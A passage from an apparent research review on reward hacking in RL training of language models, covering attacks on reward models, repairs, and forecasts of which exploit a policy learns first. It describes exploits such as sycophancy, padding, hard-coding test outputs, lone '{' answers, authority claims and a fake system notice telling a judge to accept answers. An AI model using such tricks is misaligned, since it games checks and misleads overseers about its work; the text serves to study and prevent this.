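The second reward model stands in for the gold reward, and it is more useful when the responses are stranger. In a synthetic setting where a large reward model served as the gold reward, the correlation between quality and the disagreement of two smaller reward models was −0.05 on the starting model's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's. Disagreement is therefore a fair sign of a bad response only when it is strong.

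With $\lambda$ this large, the attacker is trained to find the worst response that still scores above average on the target, whereas an ordinary policy is trained to find the response with the highest score. Suppose that response A scores 3 on the target and 2 on the second model, and response B scores 0.5 and −3. Ordinary training favours A for its higher target score. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $3 - 20 = -17$ for A and $0.5 + 30 = 30.5$ for B, so its training favours B.

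The attacker's reward also has no KL term. Its responses stay mostly readable because it starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and doesn't use the substitution table that Zhang, Huo and colleagues used in TOMPA. Starting from this model restricts the attacker only loosely, since some of its best responses contain gibberish. Adv-RM therefore tests what an attacker finds when it starts from fluent text, and provides little evidence about attackers that a KL penalty keeps close to fluent text.

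### What ordinary training found instead

For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies on the same reward models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a pair of responses that the reward model and the judge ranked in opposite orders. The table gives the success rates.

| Reward model | Judge | Over-optimised policy | Adv-RM |
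|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic setting, 8 billion parameters | Gold reward model | 8.31% | 99.31% |
| Skywork Gemma, 27 billion | People | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | People | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | People | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method, and other judges sometimes gave different results. With Llama 405B as the judge, for instance, only 24% of Adv-RM's attacks on the Llama-Nemotron model counted as successful. But Adv-RM beat the over-optimised policy by a wide margin with every judge.

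The attack's unusual objective accounts for much of the difference. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with parts of the method removed. They used their stricter test, which also requires the response to fall far below the starting model's usual quality. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% without the final filtering of responses and 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models. The over-optimised policy succeeded 2.9% of the time.

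This result shows that Adv-RM is clearly the stronger attack, but it counts against Adv-RM as a way to predict what ordinary training does, because the over-optimised policy shows what that training produces. In the synthetic setting, that policy mostly wrote good responses with small oddities such as excessive formatting, and many were no worse than the starting model's. Adv-RM found much more serious errors, which the policy had rarely, if ever, reached.

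Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of the large reward models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the Llama-Nemotron model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 rewarded responses without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues do not list excessive formatting among these weaknesses. Adv-RM's filter would probably have rejected it, because a heavily formatted but sensible answer is not bad enough to pass.

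These observations suggest low precision and low recall, but they are not enough to calculate either. The formatting appeared in the synthetic setting, while the three weaknesses belong to other reward models. Nobody sorted the responses from both sources into families and counted the overlap. The ordinary runs were also short (150 steps in the synthetic setting and 240 in the realistic one), so a longer run might have reached some of the cruder exploits.

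### Whether the repair helps for the right reason

A developer could judge a search by using its findings to repair the reward model, training a policy on the repaired model, and checking whether the policy goes wrong later than before. Bukharin and colleagues did this. They paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with better-than-average responses from the starting model, labelled the attacker's responses as rejected, and trained a new reward model on these pairs together with the original data. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

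In the realistic setting, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. In the synthetic setting, they reached a slightly higher peak gold reward and lost much less of it afterwards. They also showed little of the usual drift towards longer answers. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

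The repair delayed reward hacking even though the attack and the ordinary policy seemed to have found different exploits. This may be because the exploits share a cause, so that a reward model trained to penalize missing punctuation and misplaced gibberish also scores length and formatting more accurately.

Another possibility is that the reward model learned a much cruder rule. In every added pair, the preferred response came from the starting model and the rejected one from a model that had drifted far from it. The reward model could fit these pairs by giving lower scores to anything that does not resemble the starting model's writing. It would then act rather like a KL penalty and slow down every exploit that requires drift, whether or not the search had found it.

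The results for RRM, which recombines existing responses and doesn't search for exploits, fit this second explanation. RRM was still a strong competitor in the realistic setting, although training was less stable than with Adv-RM. So some of the benefit is available without finding exploits, and the exploits Adv-RM found added to it.

A control experiment could separate the two explanations. The developer would add the same number of pairs, but take the rejected responses from a model that had drifted just as far without exploiting the reward model. If these pairs delayed hacking by the same amount, the exploits themselves would not have contributed to the original delay.

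Repeating the attack on the repaired model is an even weaker test, because it covers only what that attack can find. Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by adding 20,000 empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to its 160,000 training examples. Its highest acceptance rate for any of their ten test phrases fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test phrases did not occur in the new training data, so the judge had generalized beyond the phrases it was trained to reject. But training a policy on that judge would search for whatever the judge still accepts, which need not resemble an opening sentence.

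### Repairs with unreadable text and fluent attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared how well repairs against one kind of attack protect a reward model from others. They took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones, and tried to edit the rejected responses until they outscored the good one. They chose the edits in three ways:

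- random changes to characters and words
- token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, with a method called HotFlip
- word swaps proposed by a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text and so suggests words that suit the context.

In a fourth attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good response and counted the attack as a success if the response's score rose. The table gives the success rates for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of edits in brackets.

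| Reward model trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
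| Several attacks combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The plausible swaps come closest to a likelihood-restricted search, and they were the most effective. They needed about half as many edits as the gradient-guided swaps, although they did not use the reward model's gradients. In the searches for prompts and neuron activations, by contrast, fluency made the search weaker.

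Part of the explanation may be that some edited responses deserved their higher scores. A word that suits its context can improve a bad answer, and Tamber and colleagues say that many of the score increases after a single plausible swap may be legitimate. They did not score the edited responses with a gold reward. A series of plausible swaps can also produce text that makes no sense, as in an attack on a search engine's ranking model where a passage about trees ended up describing rats that crave coffee.

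Training against gradient-guided swaps, which tend to produce nonsense, cut their success rate from 95.3% to 68.3% but barely reduced that of plausible swaps, which still succeeded 97.0% of the time. The plausible swaps required more edits, 76 instead of 49, so some protection carried over. Training a reward model against unreadable exploits may therefore leave it open to fluent ones.

A small search budget can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and tried as many as 256 candidates in each. When they attacked a repaired search model with a smaller budget, it looked much more robust than it was. Too little search could also explain why the attack stopped working in Adv-RM's final round. The reward model may have been sound, or the attacker may have needed more training.

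To test the repairs in ordinary training, Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on the original reward model and on models repaired against several attacks at once. Under the same KL penalty, policies trained on the repaired models drifted less from the reference policy. A language-model judge also preferred their answers to those of policies trained on the original. For a moderate repair, the judge's preference was 46.3% to 42.6% with the weaker KL penalty and 46.1% to 39.9% with the stronger one. A stronger repair helped about as much, even though it made the reward model fit held-out human preferences slightly worse than the original did, so better general accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

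The smaller drift would be expected if repair mainly teaches a reward model to score unusual text lower. But these runs used only the combined repairs, so they cannot show which attack's examples reduced the drift, or whether the fluent attacks that still worked after the repairs resemble anything a policy would learn.

### Repairs that carry over to other exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence on this point in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained defences on one kind of exploit and tested them on others. Their method trains an attacker, the Hacker, together with a detector, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a high-scoring response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a term for evading the Auditor, minus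 a KL penalty. The trained Auditor then protects an ordinary training run by reducing the reward of any response it rates as suspicious.

The experiments covered three exploits: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. The table shows how policies behaved when the Auditor had trained on only one of the three.

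| Auditor trained on | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Gamed programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Programming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained only on padded answers reduced sycophancy by 30 percentage points, almost as much as the 34 points for the Auditor trained on sycophancy. A developer who had searched for padding and then measured sycophancy would have thought the search highly relevant, although it had not found sycophancy. A relevant search mattered much more for programming, where the Auditor trained on gaming reduced it by 42 points and the other two Auditors reduced it by 13 and 10.

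Exploits also spread from one kind of task to another. A Hacker that trained only on programming tasks gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% before training. Finding one exploit may therefore be a sign of others, which is useful for a developer but makes it harder to say what any one search predicted.

Beigi and colleagues also tested ordinary repairs. They retrained the reward model once with examples from Adv-RM and once with examples from their own Hacker, then trained new policies on each version. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

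| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Gamed programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Repaired with Adv-RM's examples | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Repaired with the Hacker's examples | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM's examples removed about 60% of the added sycophancy and 39% of the added gaming, compared with about 73% and 46% for the Hacker's examples. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to Adv-RM's reliance on disagreement between reward models. Two reward models trained on similar data may both give a flattering answer a high score, and Adv-RM then misses it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. It is serious for prediction, because an ordinary policy is likely to pick up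 a fluent bias that many reward models share.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Hacker's KL penalty, because the two attackers also have different objectives and select their examples differently. The Hacker's repair led to lower helpfulness on the sycophancy task, where the resulting policy scored 70.4, compared with 72.8 after the repair with Adv-RM's examples.

Even after the better repair, the policy gamed almost a third of the programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually learn to evade, whereas their Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor itself stays fixed during training, so the policy might find its errors too in a long enough run.

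### Changing the attacker's KL penalty

Beigi and colleagues also varied the strength of the Hacker's KL penalty and measured how the protected policies behaved. This directly tests whether restricting an attacker makes its findings more useful for later training.

| Hacker's KL penalty | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Gamed programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.6% | 166 | 22.8% |
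| 0.10 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| 0.15 | 36.8% | 158 | 19.1% |
| 0.20 | 35.9% | 156 | 18.8% |

The weakest penalty gave the worst protection on all three exploits. A plausible reason is that the Hacker then produced more text that the later policy would never write, which was of little use for training the Auditor. The differences are small, at 3 to 4 percentage points for sycophancy and gaming, and Beigi and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between repeated runs. They also did not test a Hacker without any penalty, the comparison that would show most clearly what the restriction contributes.

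Above 0.10, a stronger penalty made almost no difference. If it caused the search to miss exploits that the policy later used, they were too few to affect these totals. However, the later policies had their own KL penalty of 0.05, so the result may not hold for a run without one.

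## Predicting which loophole training will exploit first

Most attacks on a reward model test only which outputs it accepts. Lyu and colleagues also measured how often the policy writes each accepted pattern, and they multiplied this rate by the pattern's acceptance rate to predict which exploit would emerge first in training. The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge. However, they tested only known patterns, and they had to teach the policy to write them.

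### A verifier that failed its tests but held up in training

The work began with a puzzle from an earlier experiment, in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a language-model verifier rechecked those the program rejected. For the verifier, they compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released with a version they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. On the rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

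The more accurate verifier did worse in training. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose well above those of GPT-4o, which served as the gold reward, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. Nothing similar happened with the original verifier.

Huang and colleagues then tested both verifiers with 13 patterns of worthless answers on 471 problems. The original verifier accepted empty symbols such as "{" 23.6% of the time and random gibberish 20.8% of the time. For the fine-tuned verifier, the rates were 29.5% and 10.6%. From these figures alone, a developer would not have expected the policy to exploit only the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original verifier's weaknesses.

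Lyu and colleagues explain this partly by large differences between individual strings, which the averages hide. When they tested "{" by itself, the fine-tuned verifier accepted it on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. The rest of their explanation is how often the policy writes each string.

### Propensity, false-positive rate and exposure

A pattern's propensity, $\hat{p}$, is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit the pattern. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. If the policy writes $N$ responses at each training step, the pattern's exposure is

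$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 4% of them are "{", and the judge accepts "{" 60% of the time. The exposure of "{" is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.6$, or 6.1. If 1% of the responses are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts this 90% of the time, its exposure is 2.3. Testing the judge alone would make "Thought process:" look like the worse flaw, but the policy collects rewards for "{" almost three times as fast. If a pattern needed 300 rewards to become established, "{" would reach that number in about 49 steps and "Thought process:" in about 130. Both would be somewhat faster in practice, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

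### Seeding the policy with exploits

Lyu and colleagues used 14 families of worthless answers, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one consisting of reasoning openers such as "Thought process:". They chose one string from each family and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it on 471 problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty.

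This policy writes few such answers by itself, and even if a judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the worthless strings. They prepared three versions of the policy. In each version, a given string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every string received each share once. This separated propensity from FPR, which might otherwise be correlated if judges tend to accept the kinds of answers that policies tend to write.

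They measured the resulting propensities from 4,000 responses, about 5% of what a training run draws. The 36 main runs were:

- 24 runs with four core judges, each on easy and hard problems with all three versions of the policy
- 9 runs with three other judges, held back to test whether the results carried over
- 3 control runs with a policy that had seen none of the strings.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each score, calculated before training, predicted what happened. The last column gives the AUROC for the 24 core runs, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

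| Score | Ranked the first exploit highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

FPR has a high AUROC because many of the comparisons are easy, since a pattern that the judge almost never accepts will not spread. It is harder to pick the first exploit from several patterns that the judge often accepts, and FPR was wrong half the time in those cases. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

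The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. Its AUROC was 0.379, worse than guessing, because the more accurate judges in this small set were often more exploitable.

Training produced an exploit in five of the runs with the three held-out judges. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first exploit in all five, while the pattern with the highest FPR was first in three. The AUROC was 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for FPR, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.066$).

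The first pattern to take hold in a run always had an exposure of at least 1.92. At least one pattern reached that level in 13 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. When exposure was twice as high, an exploit emerged in roughly half as many steps.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same three versions of the policy against both of Huang and colleagues' verifiers. On hard problems, all three exploited the fine-tuned verifier. Only one exploited the original, and it was the only one with a pattern whose exposure exceeded 1.92. This shows that a difference in FPR alone can cause one verifier to be exploited more often than the other, even when the policy is equally strong. It does not prove that this happened in the earlier experiment, because nobody measured that policy's propensities.

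### Blocked patterns and competing pairs

The seeded main runs all start from three versions of the policy, so the 12 correct predictions are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them.

Four of these runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after an audit. Blocking the pattern with the highest FPR did not change which exploit emerged first. When the rule blocked the exploit that had emerged first in the original run, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. The exposure ranking correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and the FPR ranking in none.

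In the other six runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure had either the lower FPR or the lower propensity. The patterns were:

- an authority claim ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct.")
- an empty proof, which announces that theorems will follow and then stops
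- a fake system notice that tells the judge to accept the answer
- the strings "{" and "Thought process:".

The table gives the exposure of both patterns, the predicted and actual steps at which the first exploit emerged, and the step at which the other pattern took hold, if it did.

| Higher exposure | Lower exposure | Predicted step | Actual step | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim, 3.33 | Empty proof, 1.35 | 82 | 60 | – |
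| Authority claim, 3.37 | Empty proof, 0.89 | 81 | 50 | 70 |
| "{", 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | 62 | 40 | 50 |
| "{", 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| Empty proof, 3.23 | Fake notice, 1.43 | 84 | 60 | – |
| Empty proof, 3.66 | Fake notice, 1.55 | 74 | 50 | – |

The pattern with the higher exposure emerged first in every run. FPR predicted the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and propensity predicted the wrong one in the last two.

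The timing predictions were less precise. Every exploit appeared within its 90% window, but the windows were wide. For an exploit predicted at step 82, the window ran from step 44 to step 153. All six exploits appeared early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

Lyu and colleagues chose these pairs so that the scores would disagree, and dropped another pair because the disagreement was too uncertain. The results show that exposure is the better predictor when the scores disagree, but not how often they would disagree in an ordinary project.

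### Why hard problems made the difference

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had initially solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread. Lyu and colleagues matched 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems, and the reverse never happened.

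GRPO offers an explanation, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only response the judge accepts in its group of eight, but 0.54 if the judge accepts six of them. At the start of the runs with exploitable judges, the judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

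A rejected exploit counts against the pattern, so the pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's usual responses. Lyu and colleagues build this into a second score, the expected-advantage score:

$$\hat{p} \cdot \frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. In the earlier example, "{" has a propensity of 4% and an FPR of 60%. On hard problems with $q_0 = 0.22$, it scores 0.037, compared with 0.016 for "Thought process:". On easy problems with $q_0 = 0.65$, it scores −0.004, because the judge accepts it less often than an ordinary response, while "Thought process:" still scores 0.005. The exposure of "{" is 6.1 in both cases.

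The expected-advantage score also ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, and its AUROC on the core runs was 0.993. It explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. There, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's usual responses 26%, so the pattern offered almost no advantage over them.

The easy and hard problems came from the two source datasets in different proportions, which weakens the comparison. The gap in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from a single dataset, but they did not train on problems from one dataset alone.

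### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In three of the four runs where the first exploit had the lower FPR, the pattern with the higher FPR emerged 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. These later exploits had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, well below that of any first exploit. Three other runs also had a second exploit, and in all six runs the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first.

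The expected advantage explains why. Suppose the authority claim has spread until it fills nearly every group. The judge accepts it 61% of the time, so the average acceptance in a group is also about 61%, and the authority claim no longer has an advantage on average. The judge accepts the empty proof 90% of the time, so each empty proof has an expected advantage of about 0.6. The empty proof will then spread and displace the authority claim, as long as the policy still writes it occasionally. In one of the two runs with this pair, the empty proof had already disappeared from the policy's responses, and the authority claim remained.

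This limits what a search restricted by the starting policy's likelihoods can find. In those four runs, the first exploits had propensities of 2.1% to 2.6%, and the other patterns 0.4% to 0.7%. A filter that dropped every pattern below 1% would have kept all four first exploits but removed the three that replaced them. A developer planning a short run can reasonably rank patterns by exposure. For a longer run, any pattern with a high FPR deserves attention if the policy writes it at all.

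### Rare patterns in longer runs

If a model rarely tries an exploit, training takes longer to reinforce it but can still do so. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found this for a useful behaviour in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When a model rarely tried to switch, each GRPO run usually learned to switch on all nine tested rules or on none.

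Whether a run would learn to switch could be predicted from one number, the expected count of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. About one in ten runs learned when this count was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. When switching was even rarer than in these runs, none learned it with the usual budget. With four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 did, almost exactly as many as the count predicted.

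Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count the groups that contain at least one rewarded exploit, because a second success in the same group adds little. For "{" in the earlier example, 256 responses contain 6.1 rewarded exploits on average, however the developer groups them. About 5.7 groups contain at least one if the responses are divided into 32 groups of eight, but only 3.2 do if they are divided into four groups of 64. Lyu and colleagues always used groups of eight, so they could not test whether exposure overstates the risk with larger groups.

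Experiments that reward single words show how slowly training begins to reinforce rare patterns. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for one word. The model always received the bonus when the word appeared, which corresponds to an FPR of 100%, so only propensity varied.

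| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

At step 100, 47.7% of the stories mentioned Tuesday. Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no safe level of rarity goes further than the evidence. Even without a bonus, a word that appears in 0.16% of stories would turn up about 20 times in a run of 12,800 stories, while a pattern that occurs once in a million responses would probably not appear at all. The order of the rarest words is also uncertain, because the smallest percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

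Easy tasks protected against exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but not against these bonuses. In a related experiment, the model earned a bonus for using the word "silver" and also had to meet several writing requirements. Half the responses included the word after 77 steps when the requirements were moderately hard, after 47 when they were trivial and after 38 when they were almost impossible. This is probably because the bonus was added to the task reward, so a policy that met every requirement could still gain by using "silver". A policy that already answers correctly, by contrast, gains nothing by giving "{" to a judge that accepts it.

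Ordinary training can also reinforce exploits that appear within good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with that judge. Two of the eight combinations of bias and task produced no exploit, which they attributed to the behaviour being rare. For the other six, they measured the association between the behaviour and good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio in which 1 means no association. On an instruction-following task, exploits emerged at step 116 with an odds ratio of 1.09, step 301 with 0.86 and step 478 with 0.53. On a health task, they emerged at step 68 with a ratio of 1.02, step 91 with 0.91 and step 460 with 0.57.

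Six runs is a small sample, but the order is the same on both tasks. Exposure does not account for one effect: a habit that often accompanies good answers becomes more common simply because the policy is learning the task. This omission hardly matters for "{", which never accompanies a good answer, but it could matter a lot for padding, formatting and other exploits in fluent text.

### When the starting rate is not enough

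*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on the starting policy. The paper collects 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million responses. In one environment, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own tests for its code. In another, it could hard-code the outputs of the examples shown in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks.

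A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Even with the same starting policy, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. It also varied between runs with identical settings.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns how hacking spreads from a few completed runs. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or neither. It then repeats the following steps:

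1. Choose problems in the order that the planned run will use.
2. Draw responses at random from the current probabilities.
3. Calculate each response's reward relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch.

The last step matters because hacking on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator estimates the strength of these effects from the completed runs. Repeating the whole simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

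They fitted the simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight kinds of run with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions used responses from the larger model before training, but no data from its training runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median onset of five real runs from five others with the same settings gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance.

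For one of the eight settings, both errors were exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset if hacking never reaches half the responses, which is probably what happened in this setting. For the other seven, the errors averaged 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

Simulation takes little compute once the reference runs exist. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones. Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier, perhaps because few correct answers competed with the hacks once only hard problems remained. This would fit what Lyu and colleagues found on hard problems.

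The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, where the learning rate, the problems and their order were the same for every pattern. Exposure can predict the order in which patterns emerge even if those settings change how long each one takes. But Lyu and colleagues' formula for timing comes from one set of training settings, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest it would not carry over to others.

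The simulator cannot predict which exploit will emerge, because it treats all hacking in an environment as one category. In the environment with visible examples, most of the responses that passed only those examples were ordinary mistaken programs. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate training. Hard-coding can pass the examples on almost any problem, while a mistaken program passes them on only some, so this may be another case in which a rare exploit with a higher acceptance rate took over.

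A simulation also requires small reference runs in which the policy has already hacked the same environment, and a detector that recognises the hacks. The reference runs can reveal exploits that nobody had thought to list. Developers can also update a forecast during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that asking a partly trained model what its tests would accept helped predict later hacking, even while the model still hacked rarely.

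### What the audit leaves out

Exposure can only be measured for exploits that are already known. Lyu and colleagues calculated it for 14 patterns, using detectors written for those patterns, so they would not have predicted any other exploit the policy found. A developer would first need a search or a reference run to list possible exploits, and could then rank them by exposure.

The artificial propensities are a more serious limitation. In the main runs, worthless strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern runs are closer to a realistic accident, in which a small share of bad examples slips into the training data. But no run tested whether exposure predicts exploits that a policy develops on its own. The evidence is also limited to 300-step runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

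None of the runs had a KL penalty. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum implies that a penalty would hold back low-propensity patterns more than others, and it might prevent some takeovers.

Whether sampling can rule out an exploit also depends on batch size. A pattern absent from 4,000 sampled responses probably has a propensity below 0.075%. With 256 responses per step, its exposure would then be at most 0.19, far too low for an exploit to emerge within 300 steps. But Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per step, which raises that limit to about 6. The level of 1.92 may not apply to such large batches, because each response has less influence on the update. Still, 4,000 samples are too few to rule out an exploit in a run of that size. A developer would need a more efficient way to estimate rare propensities, such as importance sampling.

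### Total probability and perplexity

Exposure also favors likely outputs, because a pattern that the policy rarely writes scores low even if the judge always accepts it. Perplexity is a poor substitute for propensity because it averages over tokens. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the measured propensity with the total log-likelihood of each pattern's string under the starting policy, the AUROC was 0.976, about the same as before. When they used the log-likelihood per token, it fell to 0.543. Ranking by FPR alone gave 0.937.

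Suppose 4% of the policy's responses are the single token "{". That response has a perplexity of 25. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a negative log-likelihood of 0.5, has a perplexity of 1.6, but the policy writes it about once in 22,000 responses. A perplexity filter would favor the sentence, although the policy writes "{" almost 900 times as often.

This side analysis covered nine exploits in seven runs, and the strings were fixed in advance, so it does not show how a perplexity penalty would affect a search. But it suggests that a developer who ranks findings by likelihood should use the probability of the whole exploit.

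In a run without a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues' policy learned to exploit the reward by writing gibberish. This is a more direct warning about fluency filters, because a search restricted to fluent text would have missed that exploit.

None of the studies described so far has run the same search with and without a fluency restriction and compared the exploits found each way with those a policy later used. Tamber and colleagues came closest, but they did not check whether their policies used the exploits that either kind of attack had found.

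The missing experiment would take little compute at a small scale. Researchers could search one judge for exploits in three ways: with no restriction, with a perplexity limit, and with a limit on total probability under the starting policy. They would record the exploits each search finds, then train several policies on that judge. Each of Lyu and colleagues' main runs took about five hours on one GPU. It would be harder to find a small policy that exploits a judge without seeding, and to sort its exploits into families without knowing in advance what they will be.

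## Estimating rare exploits with text the policy finds natural

Importance sampling can estimate how often a policy produces an exploit that is too rare to appear in a few thousand of its responses. The method samples from a second model that writes the exploit often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. The correction is reliable only if the second model arrives at the exploit in the ways the policy would. When EleutherAI tried the method on programming exploits, its early estimates were far too low, but their trend still helped predict which exploits the policy would learn.

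### Importance sampling

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes response $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the second model, the generator, writes it. Let $E(y)$ be 1 if the response is an exploit and 0 otherwise. From $N$ of the generator's responses, the estimate of the policy's exploit rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, E(y_i)$$

The ratio $p/q$ is called the importance weight. If the generator can write every exploit that the policy can, the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions.

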